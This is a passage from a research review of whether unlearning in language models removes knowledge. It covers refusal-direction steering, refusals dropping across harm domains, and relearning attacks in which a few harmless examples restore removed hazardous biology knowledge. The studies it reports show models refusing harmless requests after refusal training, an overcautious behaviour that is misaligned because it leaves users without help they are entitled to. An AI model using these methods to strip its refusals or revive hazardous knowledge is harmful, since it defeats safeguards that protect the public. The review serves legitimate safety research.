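|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
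| Object shortcut suppressed | 60.2 points | none | 62.4 points |
| Background shortcut suppressed | none | 36.4 points | 35.8 points |
| Both suppressed | 4.7 points | 0.3 points | 6.3 points |

Suppressing the object shortcut made the accuracy drop caused by a misleading background nearly four times as large. Li, Evtimov and colleagues conclude that reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on others. Suppressing both shortcuts avoided the problem, but the method used to do so lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 97.6% to 71.1%.

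*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) later gave a theory that explains the result without the remaining shortcut growing stronger. In its linear model, each clue counts as a weighted vote, and the classifier is right if the votes for the correct answer outweigh those against it. Suppose the car's shape has a weight of 1, the object 1 and the background 1.5.

| Misleading clues | All three clues vote | The object no longer votes |
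|---|---|---|
| Background only | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 (right) | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 (wrong) |
| Background and object | 1 − 1 − 1.5 = −1.5 (wrong) | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 (wrong) |

The background's weight stays at 1.5, but the classifier starts to fail on images with a misleading background because the object no longer happens to push it toward the right answer. Alavi proved that in this model, worst-case performance never declines as training suppresses more shortcuts, though performance on particular kinds of image can. Deep networks trained on synthetic and real images showed the same pattern.

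The UrbanCars results fit this explanation well. With the object shortcut suppressed, accuracy fell about as far when only the background was misleading as when both clues were, as expected if the object no longer affects the prediction. Images with two misleading clues also became slightly easier, which would be surprising if the background had gained much influence of its own.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Many pictures of cartons in the ImageNet training data carry a watermark, so classifiers tend to label watermarked images as cartons. Adding a watermark to the test images raised accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points after standard training, and by 36 points after training meant to reduce reliance on texture. But the ImageNet test set has only 50 images per class, so the 6-point difference is only three images.

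Of the proposed mechanisms, suppressing a shortcut comes closest to strengthening a related skill, because the suppressed shortcut stays suppressed while the model relies more on another. But the remaining shortcut only determines more of the answers. It is no more reliable than before, just as someone who forgets the multiplication table calculates more often without getting better at it.

### Self-repair in language models

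Disabling one part of a language model can also lead other parts to compensate. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and after the last layer the model converts that total into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how much each layer of a seven-billion-weight model directly raised the logit of the model's preferred answer to a factual prompt, such as which sport an athlete plays. They then replaced one layer's output with its output for a different prompt.

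The logit fell by much less than the disabled layer had contributed. A later attention layer, which moves information between words, often contributed more than before. Late layers of another type, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, lowered it less. Together, these effects restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle of the network, where they were strongest. At that rate, disabling a layer that contributes 2 to the logit lowers the logit by only 0.6, so the odds of the answer fall by a factor of 1.8 instead of 7.4.

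When a layer is disabled, the rest of the model can compensate immediately, without further training or any change to its weights. This restores the answer that the disabled layer was supporting, so it is an example of a targeted capability returning rather than a related one growing stronger. For unlearning, this means that disabling the layer that seems to hold a fact may not remove the fact.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, later tested the effect on ordinary text in several model families by disabling single attention heads (the smaller units that make up an attention layer). They measured self-repair by subtracting the change in the head's own contribution from the change in the logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens.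 Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the next token better without the head. Even then, the gain was on the same prediction the head had been helping with.

One mechanism that Rushing and Nanda propose for this repair could in principle also affect related skills. Before computing the logits, the model rescales the running total to a standard size. Disabling a head often makes the total smaller, so rescaling amplifies everything else in it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this may account for about 30% of the repair. If the amplification is 2%, a logit of 15 rises by 0.3. However, all the logits are multiplied by the same factor, so their order stays the same and the model only becomes more confident in the answer it already ranked highest. RMU should have the opposite effect on hazardous text, because it makes activations larger, so rescaling shrinks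 everything else.

Some self-repair may be a by-product of how layers normally work together. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. In Llama 3.1 8B, when the strength of one layer's contribution was changed, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Disabling a layer would therefore also reduce the correction that follows it, which would look like repair. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 doesn't show this correction pattern but does show self-repair.

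### Concepts that return after pruning

Further training gives a model more opportunity to reorganize. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained three small language models to recognize names in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how strongly they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and then retrained each model on the original task.

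Pruning reduced DistilBERT's F1 score, which accounts for both missed names and false alarms, from 0.937 to 0.034 on name recognition. After two passes through the training data, the score recovered to 0.915. The concept tended to return in neurons that had previously responded to something similar, often in earlier layers. For example, one neuron that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" began to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well. The researchers caution that the scores vary widely, so the link between a neuron's old and new meanings is uncertain.

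This is another case in which the removed capability came back, and the training data included the place names that the pruning had removed. Neighboring neurons took over the lost function, but that doesn't mean the model got better at the concepts those neurons had represented before.

DistilGPT2's overall score, which covers the names of people and organizations as well as places, improved from 0.434 before pruning to 0.507 after eight passes of retraining. The simplest explanation is extra training, since the original model had received only three passes. The score also rose slightly, from 0.443 to 0.453, when the researchers pruned random neurons instead. To find out whether the pruning itself helped, they would need to compare these models with an unpruned one that had the same extra training.

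*Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses unlearning to make fine-tuning more effective. Removing one skill could therefore help a developer teach the model another. But the gain would depend on the new training, so it wouldn't show that removal alone strengthens a related skill.

### Side effects of redirecting activations

The largest reported gains come from a variant of RMU. Standard RMU pushes a model's activations on hazardous text in a random direction. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead used directions that represent concepts, such as truthfulness. To find the truthfulness direction, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the model's activations on true answers from those on false ones, then scaled the classifier's weights to length one. During unlearning, they trained the model to shift its activations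 on hazardous biology and computing text in that direction, while keeping its activations on Wikipedia text the same.

They found other directions by comparing prompts with and without instructions. For example, a bare prompt might contain only a country's name, while the fuller prompt also asked for its capital. They then tested the unlearned models with bare prompts. The last column of the table shows how the original models did with instructions or, for the math problems, five worked examples.

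| Task and model | Original | Random direction | Chosen direction | Original with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers, Zephyr-7B | 39.0% | 38.4% | 44.9% | not applicable |
| Truthful answers, Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 28.6% | 34.1% | not applicable |
| Capital cities, Zephyr-7B | 24.6% | 11.2% | 69.0% | 91.5% |
| Capital cities, Mistral-7B | 11.9% | 7.7% | 70.4% | 91.5% |
| Antonyms, Zephyr-7B | 6.1% | 14.6% | 39.0% | 74.4% |
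| Past tenses, Zephyr-7B | 1.8% | 1.6% | 27.2% | 83.4% |
| Math problems, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 6.8% | 47.2% | 81.8% |

These gains come from the chosen direction rather than from the removal. On Zephyr, a random direction removed the hazardous knowledge about as well as the truthfulness direction did, but it left truthfulness on the multiple-choice test almost unchanged. The WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 25.6% with the random direction and to 28.2% with the truthfulness direction. Dang and colleagues also added the truthfulness direction to the original models' activations without any unlearning. Truthfulness rose again, while the hazardous knowledge stayed in place or declined only together with general knowledge.

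The gains on capitals, antonyms and tenses also come from exposing skills the model already had. The original Zephyr named more than 90% of the capitals correctly when the prompt asked for them. After unlearning, it behaved as if the prompt had included part of that instruction.

The math results are a little less clear-cut. A direction based on prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen's score on GSM+, a harder set of problems, from 10.8% to 20.7%. The original model scored only 11.4% with such a prompt, so the direction helped more than the prompt did. But the original model scored 59.4% when given five worked examples, so a score of 20.7% was also well within its existing ability.

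The worked-examples direction lowered Qwen's MMLU score from 71.8% to 58.7%. Qwen's WMDP score fell only from 64.4% to 41.6%, so much of the hazardous knowledge probably remained. Improving one task could also harm others. When Zephyr got better at capitals, its antonym score fell from 6.1% to zero.

The random direction did produce one gain that the removal itself might explain. Antonym scores rose from 6.1% on Zephyr and 1.2% on Mistral to 14.6% on both. But the original models scored 74.4% and 59.7% when given instructions, so there is no reason to think unlearning improved their knowledge of antonyms. It may instead have changed how they interpreted a prompt with no instructions.

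Some side effects changed a model's behavior rather than its skills. With a direction for positive sentiment, Zephyr labeled 44.9% of negative reviews as positive, up from 13.3%. With a refusal direction, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused every harmless request in the test, up from 3.8%. Removing that direction from its activations on the hazardous text instead cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98.1% to 1.9%. A developer could therefore weaken a model's knowledge of dangerous biology while making it answer almost any other dangerous question, which would expose other hazardous capabilities without strengthening them.

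### Evidence on hazardous skills

A brief literature search found no direct measurement of one hazardous skill improving because a developer had removed another. The search was not thorough, so such a result may exist.

The closest experiment is in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026), which treated the biology, cybersecurity and chemistry parts of WMDP as separate targets in three models with roughly four to eight billion weights. Its method finds the components that matter most for the target, then edits them only in directions that seem to matter little for general ability. In Qwen3-8B, it cut the biology score from 64.8% to 37.8%, and the model kept about 96% of its performance on general tests.

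Das and Roy found "limited interference" when they tested the hazardous domains they had not targeted. This is some evidence against both large gains and large losses, at least with a method designed to avoid side effects. It doesn't rule out small gains, or gains within a domain. Biology and cybersecurity have little in common, so a test of two kinds of pathogen would give better evidence about closely related capabilities.

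Studies that remove harmless skills also mostly measure losses. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) removed mathematical, coding and language skills from models. Performance on the removed skill fell by more than 80%, while general knowledge and other skills fell by less than 10%. Knowing that the other losses were small is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show whether any single skill improved.

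### What a convincing demonstration needs

To show that removing one capability strengthens a related one, researchers must bring out the model's best performance before and after the removal, with equal effort each time. In the study by Dang and colleagues, unlearning appeared to nearly triple Zephyr's knowledge of capitals with a bare prompt, but giving the original model a single instruction disproved this.

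Researchers would also need to separate the effect of removing this target from the effects of unlearning in general. One control is to remove an unrelated topic of similar size with the same method. Another is to train on the retain set without removing anything. The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | Best score on the neighbor |
|---|---|
| Original | 70% |
| Trained only on the retain set | 72% |
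| Unrelated topic removed | 73% |
| Target removed | 76% |

The neighboring skill has gained six points in all, but three also appear when the developer removes an unrelated topic, so only the other three could be due to removing this target. A three-point gain would still be worth knowing about if the neighboring skill were dangerous.

Detecting a gain in a remaining skill takes a fairly large test. Suppose the model answers the same 1,000 questions before and after the removal, and 8% of its answers change from wrong to right while 5% change from right to wrong. The net gain of three points has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so it is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of questions. With 100 questions, the standard error would be about 3.6 points, which is larger than the gain.

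Scores vary from one unlearning run to the next, and adding test questions doesn't remove that variation. In Das and Roy's experiments, repeated runs of the same method gave target scores with a standard deviation of about one point. If scores on the neighboring skill vary as much, a gain of one or two points in a single run is weak evidence that the skill improved. Researchers should repeat both the removal and the controls with different random starting points, and check that the gain appears consistently.

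Researchers should also report each related skill separately, since an average can hide a gain in one of them. But testing more skills produces more false gains. With 40 skills and the usual 5% threshold, about two will show a significant change by chance, and one of those will probably be a gain. Researchers can guard against this by naming the skill they expect to improve before testing, or by confirming the gain with new questions and new runs.

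Multiple-choice questions can also make a skill seem stronger than it is. A model that has lost some knowledge may rely more on test-taking tricks, as the car classifier relied on the background when it lost the object. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A neighboring skill on which the model had scored 40% could therefore seem to improve because the model had started choosing the longest answer. Open-ended questions, or answer choices of equal length, would prevent this.

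Researchers could run the first tests on harmless skills. Zhao and colleagues have already made models unlearn 20 classic algorithms, one at a time. After each removal, researchers could test the model on the other 19, and any repeatable gain would be a reason to look for the same effect in hazardous skills.

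## Whether suppressing or freeing one kind of harmful answer changes the others

A chatbot may know how to break into a computer and still decline to explain it. If a developer weakens its refusals on another topic and it starts answering hacking requests too, users gain access to a dangerous skill, although the model has learned nothing new. What they get depends on both its willingness and its ability:

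share of requests answered usefully = share attempted × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a model attempts 10% of hacking requests and half of its attempts succeed, so users get useful answers to 5% of their requests. If the model later attempts 80% with the same skill, that share rises to 40%. Even if the change also reduces the model's skill, so that only 40% of attempts succeed, the share is 32%, more than six times the original.

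### Unlearning one set of harmful answers

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, an early study, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether suppressing some harmful answers also suppresses others. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and randomly chose 100 for training and kept the rest for testing. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to unlearn harmful answers to the training requests and refuse instead, using 1,000 ordinary conversations to preserve the models' general ability. For comparison, they also trained models to refuse the same requests without unlearning the harmful answers.

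The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to the unseen requests. No jailbreaks appeared in the training data.

| Model and type of request | No defense | Refusal training only | Unlearning and refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, plain request | 67% | 34% | 1% |
| Mistral, handwritten jailbreaks | 74% | 27% | 2% |
| Mistral, start of the answer supplied | 92% | 85% | 0% |
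| Mistral, automated rewording (PAIR) | 73% | 65% | 26% |
| Llama, plain request | 25% | 17% | 0% |
| Llama, handwritten jailbreaks | 68% | 54% | 1% |
| Llama, start of the answer supplied | 87% | 88% | 0% |
| Llama, automated rewording (PAIR) | 80% | 69% | 15% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread of the effect from one harmful answer to others to similarities in how the model represents those answers internally. In plots of Llama's activations, harmful answers to different requests clustered together, apart from harmless answers. Jailbreaks moved the requests into new clusters, which may be why training a model to recognize and refuse harmful requests worked poorly against jailbreaks. The harmful answers remained similar however the user worded the request.

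Harmful answers also share steps. One training answer about buying a handgun as a minor suggested using a fake ID. After unlearning, the probability of suggesting a fake ID in an answer to an unseen request about airport security fell from 15% to less than one in a million.

It is less clear that the models lost knowledge. Zhang and colleagues use "harmful knowledge" for anything needed to produce a harmful answer, even if that answer is a racist joke, and some of their results look more like the models became less willing to answer. After unlearning, the probability that Llama would begin its answer with "Here" was close to zero for one unseen harmful request but still 93% for a question about business etiquette in Japan. The two models also gave detailed, useful answers to 97 and 99 of 100 harmless questions on related topics, such as how cash machines work. Llama refused 30% of harmless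 questions that sound dangerous, up from 4% before unlearning.

The spread was weaker for some kinds of harm. When the researchers tried 240 questions from another benchmark, many of the failures involved discrimination, hate speech, privacy or sexual content. They suggest that such harms are subtle or depend on context, so there is no compact set of steps to unlearn. Each category had only 15 questions, so the category scores are rough.

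### Training on one category of harm

Zhang and colleagues split the requests at random, so both halves probably covered similar kinds of harm. Leaving a whole category out of training is a harder test, which Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They started with a version of Mistral-7B that had been trained to be helpful but had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 92% of HarmBench requests.

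They then trained some copies to respond safely to many kinds of harmful request, and others to respond safely to just one kind, either harassment or illegal acts. They removed any weapons requests from the harassment data and any misinformation requests from the illegal-acts data. Each type of training came in four versions, each based on a different ethical outlook, and the ranges below cover all four.

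| Safety training | Harmful answers overall | On chemical and biological harm | On misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 98% | 91% |
| Many categories | 4% to 16% | 8% to 14% | 3% to 24% |
| Harassment only | 19% to 36% | 32% to 44% | 9% to 52% |
| Illegal acts only | 10% to 19% | 5% to 14% | 13% to 29% |

Learning to respond safely to harassment requests more than halved the model's harmful answers about chemical and biological harm. The examples taught the model how to respond and gave it no reason to forget any chemistry, so this is good evidence that a change in willingness to answer can spread between categories. The effect may be large partly because of the starting point, since a model that refuses almost nothing can improve the most from examples of refusal.

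But suppression doesn't spread evenly. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation that includes the GPT and Grok models, found an average gap of 16.8 points between a model's best and worst categories on tests of safety alignment. Refusals can also spread to harmless questions. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that models tend to refuse harmless questions whose internal representations are similar to those of harmful training examples. It also reports that models refuse these questions less often when rewording reduces the similarity.

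### Removing refusals in one domain

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) instead used unlearning to make Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B stop refusing in one domain, either cybersecurity or physical safety. They then measured refusals in seven domains. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

| Domain | Mistral, original | Mistral, cybersecurity refusals removed | Mistral, safety refusals removed | Qwen, original | Qwen, cybersecurity refusals removed | Qwen, safety refusals removed |
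|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |

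Removing safety refusals reduced cybersecurity refusals almost as much as targeting cybersecurity directly. Removing cybersecurity refusals had a much narrower effect. On Mistral, it cut safety refusals by 30 points, but refusals in the remaining domains fell by at most about six. On Qwen, the largest drop outside cybersecurity was about ten points, for sensitive content.

The difference may be partly due to the breadth of the two domains. The safety prompts came from several general collections of harmful requests, while the cybersecurity prompts came from one specialized benchmark. Removing Qwen's safety refusals also took a heavier form of training, which could explain some of the wider damage.

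For bias and toxicity, the judge, another language model, checked whether each answer was biased or toxic, so these figures aren't refusal rates in the ordinary sense. A typical bias question describes two people of different religions fleeing a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. Answering that it's impossible to tell counts as a success. Mistral's fall from 96.5% to 39.5% therefore means that it gave many more biased answers, which is a change in behavior rather than the release of hidden knowledge.

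Mushtaq and colleagues then tried to contain the spread by adding refusals from the other domains to the retain set. They describe the repair as large but incomplete, which fits the cybersecurity results better than the bias results. Mistral's cybersecurity refusal rate rose to 69.5%, slightly above its original level, but its bias score recovered only 17 of the 57 points it had lost. Qwen's cybersecurity refusal rate rose from 13% to 55%, still below the original 93%.

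They also looked in the original Mistral model for signs that a removal would spread to other domains. At an early layer, the direction that represents cybersecurity was most similar to the activations on safety prompts, while the direction for safety overlapped with every other domain. This matches how far each removal spread, and such overlap is also suspected of causing collateral damage to knowledge. But they compared the patterns by eye, with two removals on one model, and the overlap doesn't explain why Mistral's toxicity score barely fell.

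### Why neighbors usually move the same way

In the studies by Zhang, Mushtaq and their colleagues, suppressing or freeing harmful answers in one domain mostly had the same effect in neighboring domains. One possible reason is that a model has a general tendency to refuse, which training on any category can strengthen or weaken.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found partial support for this in three models with seven to nine billion weights. They studied 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech and of questions too incomplete to answer. For each kind, they subtracted the model's average activations on harmless prompts from those on prompts it should refuse. The resulting directions differed from one kind to another, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 in one model.

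Pushing the activations along almost any of these directions made the models refuse nearly everything, even harmless requests. The effect was similar across directions partly because the researchers had chosen pushes strong enough to produce a high refusal rate. Removing a single direction had less effect, reversing fewer than a quarter of the original refusals in 27 of 33 combinations of model and direction. Removing a direction based on all 11 kinds reversed 70% to 87%. Refusals therefore seem to have a common core, but removing the direction for one kind often leaves refusals of the other kinds in place.

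*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that refusals of harmful requests have a simple structure, distinct from that of refusals in other contexts. This may help explain a result in *Refusal Steering*, in which García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) adjusted the activations of an 80-billion-weight Qwen model while it was running. The model stopped refusing questions about politically sensitive topics in China but continued to refuse harmful requests. Their method selects settings that disturb other answers as little as possible, so the result shows that one kind of refusal can be removed while another remains, but not that this is typical.

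A shared topic may also be a poor predictor of which other harmful answers a model becomes willing to give. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful responses from one combination of topic and task at a time, such as financial advice or medical tutoring. Harmful behavior spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same topic. A model trained to give harmful medical advice might therefore become more likely to give harmful financial advice than to write harmful medical summaries.

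Good behavior spread more evenly than harmful behavior. Training on harmless responses from almost any single combination nearly eliminated the harmful behavior. But these models had behaved well before the harmful training, and restoring earlier behavior may be easier than teaching new behavior.

### Cases in which neighbors moved the opposite way

In the clearest exception, Dang and colleagues made a model unlearn hazardous knowledge and almost eliminated its refusals of harmful requests at the same time. But they deliberately chose a training target that removed the refusal direction, so the result doesn't show that unlearning usually has this effect.

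Attempts to reduce social bias have produced less deliberate exceptions. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models with seven to eight billion weights to answer questions about gender without bias. Accuracy also rose on questions about age, race, religion and every other attribute they tested. But all three models became significantly less accurate on questions about physical appearance that gave too little information for an answer.

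The correct answer to such questions is "unknown", so these models probably became more willing to name someone. Their training may have encouraged this, because half of the gender questions contained enough information to identify the right person. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the new mistakes followed stereotypes.

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) ran 160 experiments on ten models, each aimed at bias about gender, race, religion or professions. They then tested the other three kinds of bias and found a significantly worse score in 31.5% of cases. Their score combines fairness with coherence:

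score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

S is the percentage of examples in which the model prefers a stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. A model with a coherence of 90 and an S of 60 scores 72. If its coherence falls to 80 while S stays the same, its score falls to 64, although it is no more biased. The 31.5% therefore includes some general damage. But Chand and colleagues also plotted stereotyping separately, and it often fell for the target and rose elsewhere.

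A change aimed at refusal itself can also have mixed effects. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes removing a refusal direction at one layer of OLMo-3, an open model. The change reversed the model's decision on about half of the requests, producing 33 new refusals and 17 new cases of compliance, even though the model judged the requests about as accurately as before.

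These exceptions give little reason to expect that suppressing answers about one weapon will make a model more willing to help with another. In the experiments by Del Pinal and colleagues, harmful answers became less common in every category under every version of the training. However, the drop in accuracy on physical appearance shows that a single category can still be an exception.

### Why a refusal score cannot show a change in skill

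A refusal score measures whether a model tries to answer, not how good the answer is. After Qwen lost its safety refusals, it answered a request about a nail bomb but confused the device with nail polish remover. Mushtaq and colleagues correctly present this as an example of compliance, but it doesn't show any skill at making bombs.

Refusals can also change form. In an earlier attempt to remove Qwen's safety refusals, the model stopped warning a user not to put a fork in a wall socket. Instead, it produced an imitation of an access-denied web page, which was neither a usual refusal nor harmful help.

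Grading only the answers a model gives doesn't solve the problem, because a change in its willingness to answer also changes which questions it attempts. For example, a hypothetical model could correctly answer 50 of 100 hacking questions if it tried them all.

| | Questions attempted | Correct answers | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusals weaken | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| After refusals weaken | 80 | 45 | 56% |

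The number of correct answers has risen fivefold and the success rate has fallen by more than a third, although the model's skill has not changed. Comparing the two versions at their best means giving them the same questions under conditions where neither refuses. Multiple-choice exams come close to this, as do harmless tasks that need the same skill, such as finding a flaw in practice code.

Removing refusals doesn't seem to improve a model's scores on tests of general ability. Mistral's MMLU score fell from 59.1% to 58.0% when it lost its safety refusals, and Qwen's fell from 71.7% to 71.5%. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of removing refusals from several models and found that general performance fell by an average of 13.4% with one and 2.2% with the other. These tests don't cover dangerous skills, but they show that a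 model's general ability can fall when it becomes more willing to help.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades the content of each answer instead of counting refusals, and scores safety and helpfulness separately in each category of harm. Such grades could distinguish a garbled answer about a bomb from a usable one. But a higher grade could be evidence of greater skill only if it came from questions that both versions of the model attempt.

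## What relearning experiments show about related knowledge

Someone who can train a model further may be able to bring back what a developer removed. Researchers call this *relearning*, and the training text often covers a neighbor instead of the target. Suppose a developer removes knowledge of dangerous virology, someone else trains the model on harmless articles about flu, and the dangerous answers return. There are three possible explanations:

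- The knowledge was still *stored* in the weights, and the training only made the model use it again.
- The articles *retaught* the knowledge, because they contained the answers.
- The model *inferred* the answers from what the articles did contain.

If the model still stored the knowledge, the removal failed. If the articles retaught it, the result is weak evidence about the removal, since any capable model can learn from a text that contains the answers. If the model inferred it from related knowledge, it could recover the knowledge even after a perfect removal.

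The cleanest way to tell these apart is to give the same training to a model that never learned the target. This table shows invented scores for a test with four answer choices.

| Model | Before the flu articles | After the flu articles |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 28% | 60% |
| Model that never learned the target, if the knowledge was stored | 25% | 27% |
| Model that never learned the target, if the articles taught or implied it | 25% | 58% |

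If the comparison model reaches only 27%, the articles can't explain the unlearned model's 60%. If it reaches 58%, the articles either contained the answers or implied them, and reading the articles should show which. But training a comparison model from scratch is expensive, so most researchers choose training text that neither contains nor implies the answers.

### Recovery from harmless text

Li and colleagues, who introduced RMU, had already found that training on the whole forget set could bring the hazardous knowledge back, as Łucki, Wei and colleagues recount in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). Because the forget set covers the target knowledge itself, this test can't distinguish knowledge the model kept from knowledge it was taught again.

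In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B on general background about the topics of 15 WMDP questions, after a language model had filtered out passages that answered test questions. The models then wrote answers to 70 questions, and another model graded them from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and rose to 6.2 after the further training, close to its level before unlearning. Background on 15 topics is unlikely to imply the answers to most of the 70 questions, so the models probably still had much of this knowledge after unlearning.

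They also varied the training text and measured the model's score on multiple-choice questions.

| Further training after gradient ascent | WMDP score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Gibberish | 25.1% |
| Relevant background in German | 43.8% |
| Relevant background in English | 47.8% |

This result is weaker evidence than it looks that related text is especially effective at restoring the target, because gibberish, unlike the background text, is both off topic and meaningless. Sensible text about something else would be a better control.

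In a smaller experiment, Hu and colleagues tested how the strength of an association affects relearning. They had Llama-2-7B memorize lists of first names in which "Anthony" was followed by "Mark", then made it unlearn the lists. Next they trained it on text that stopped at "Anthony" and checked whether it would write "Mark" again. After the longest retraining, it did so in all 100 tests if the pair had originally appeared seven times per list, in 23% if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. Nobody can infer "Mark" from "Anthony", so the model still stored the association after unlearning, and a stronger association was easier to revive.

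Łucki and colleagues trained unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on only ten examples from a general biology collection that excludes the hazardous topics. General biology is closely related to hazardous biology, although they call these examples unrelated. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions.

| Method | After removal | After ten biology examples |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
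| NPO with a retain term | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

RMU's gain of almost 32 points means about 400 more correct answers out of 1,273 questions. Ten examples can't teach or imply that many answers, so this is strong evidence that RMU had left the knowledge in place. The two unlearning methods also behaved much like refusal training, which nobody expects to remove knowledge. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully.

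### Facts that do not imply each other

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that rules out inference more directly. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights of a model that has truly lost this fact should look the same, apart from random variation in training. Formally,

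I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ stands for the weights before the removal, U for the unlearning method and Y for the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it. They collect facts that don't imply each other, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Knowing when one treaty was signed doesn't reveal the exact year of an unrelated earthquake, so a high score on the remaining facts means that the model had still stored them. They report

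recovery rate = unlearned model's score after retraining ÷ original model's score after the same retraining

Dividing by the retrained original's score allows for any benefit from practice with the question format.

The experiments covered RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Guessing inflates this figure somewhat because each question has four choices. If the original model scores 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 52.8%, which is still about 79% of the original knowledge after correcting for guessing.

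In one of their datasets, Deeb and Roger sorted the subjects of the MMLU exam into ten broad categories with little shared information. They unlearned five categories, retrained the model on four of those and tested it on the fifth. The model recovered the knowledge in the fifth category about as well as it did when the retraining and test facts came from a single subject. Here the two sets of facts had little in common except that they had been unlearned together. The retraining therefore probably undid a general tendency to answer such questions wrongly, and a shared topic wasn't necessary.

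Two further checks used invented people with random birthdays. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining on other people's, so the retraining text contained almost no information about the tested birthdays. Deeb and Roger also built a model that was certain to retain the birthdays in its weights while hiding them. It scored 35% before retraining and 83% after, which confirms that the test can detect stored knowledge.

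The design needs facts that researchers can separate cleanly. Deeb and Roger point out that the skill of writing code is hard to divide into parts that don't help with each other. Their evidence is therefore strong for facts, but it doesn't show whether a skill that returns after removal was still stored, was retaught or was inferred.

### Facts that stayed lost

The random birthdays also produced the main exception. The model had learned them in a short extra round of training, and the recovery rate was below 35% after two of the three unlearning methods. The third method, RMU, again left most of the knowledge recoverable.

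Deeb and Roger first reported the opposite result. Roger explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024) that some invented people had accidentally been given two birthdays, and that the removal held up once this was corrected. He concludes that experiments on facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. Many of the studies of invented people and authors discussed earlier have this weakness.

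It is unclear why these facts were easier to remove. A reader of Roger's essay suggested that random birthdays have no links to each other, so the model stores each one separately and retraining on some can't restore the rest. If so, ordinary knowledge would be recoverable because of its links to related facts. Roger replied that the exact years of historical events also seem to be isolated facts, yet retraining recovered them about as easily as the more connected facts in WMDP and MMLU. He thinks it more likely that fine-tuning changes a model only shallowly. His point is a good one, but a single dataset of fine-tuned facts can't settle the question.

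Another reader raised a harder problem. Even if a method removed everything about Harry Potter from a model, the gap might be recognizable enough that the model could fill it in from a little related text. Roger answered that a gap so easy to fill would offer little protection anyway. That is right about safety, but recovery would then no longer prove that the model had kept the knowledge. The objection has little force for exact dates, which have to be remembered, but more for skills, whose parts support each other.

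### Why training on one fact restores another

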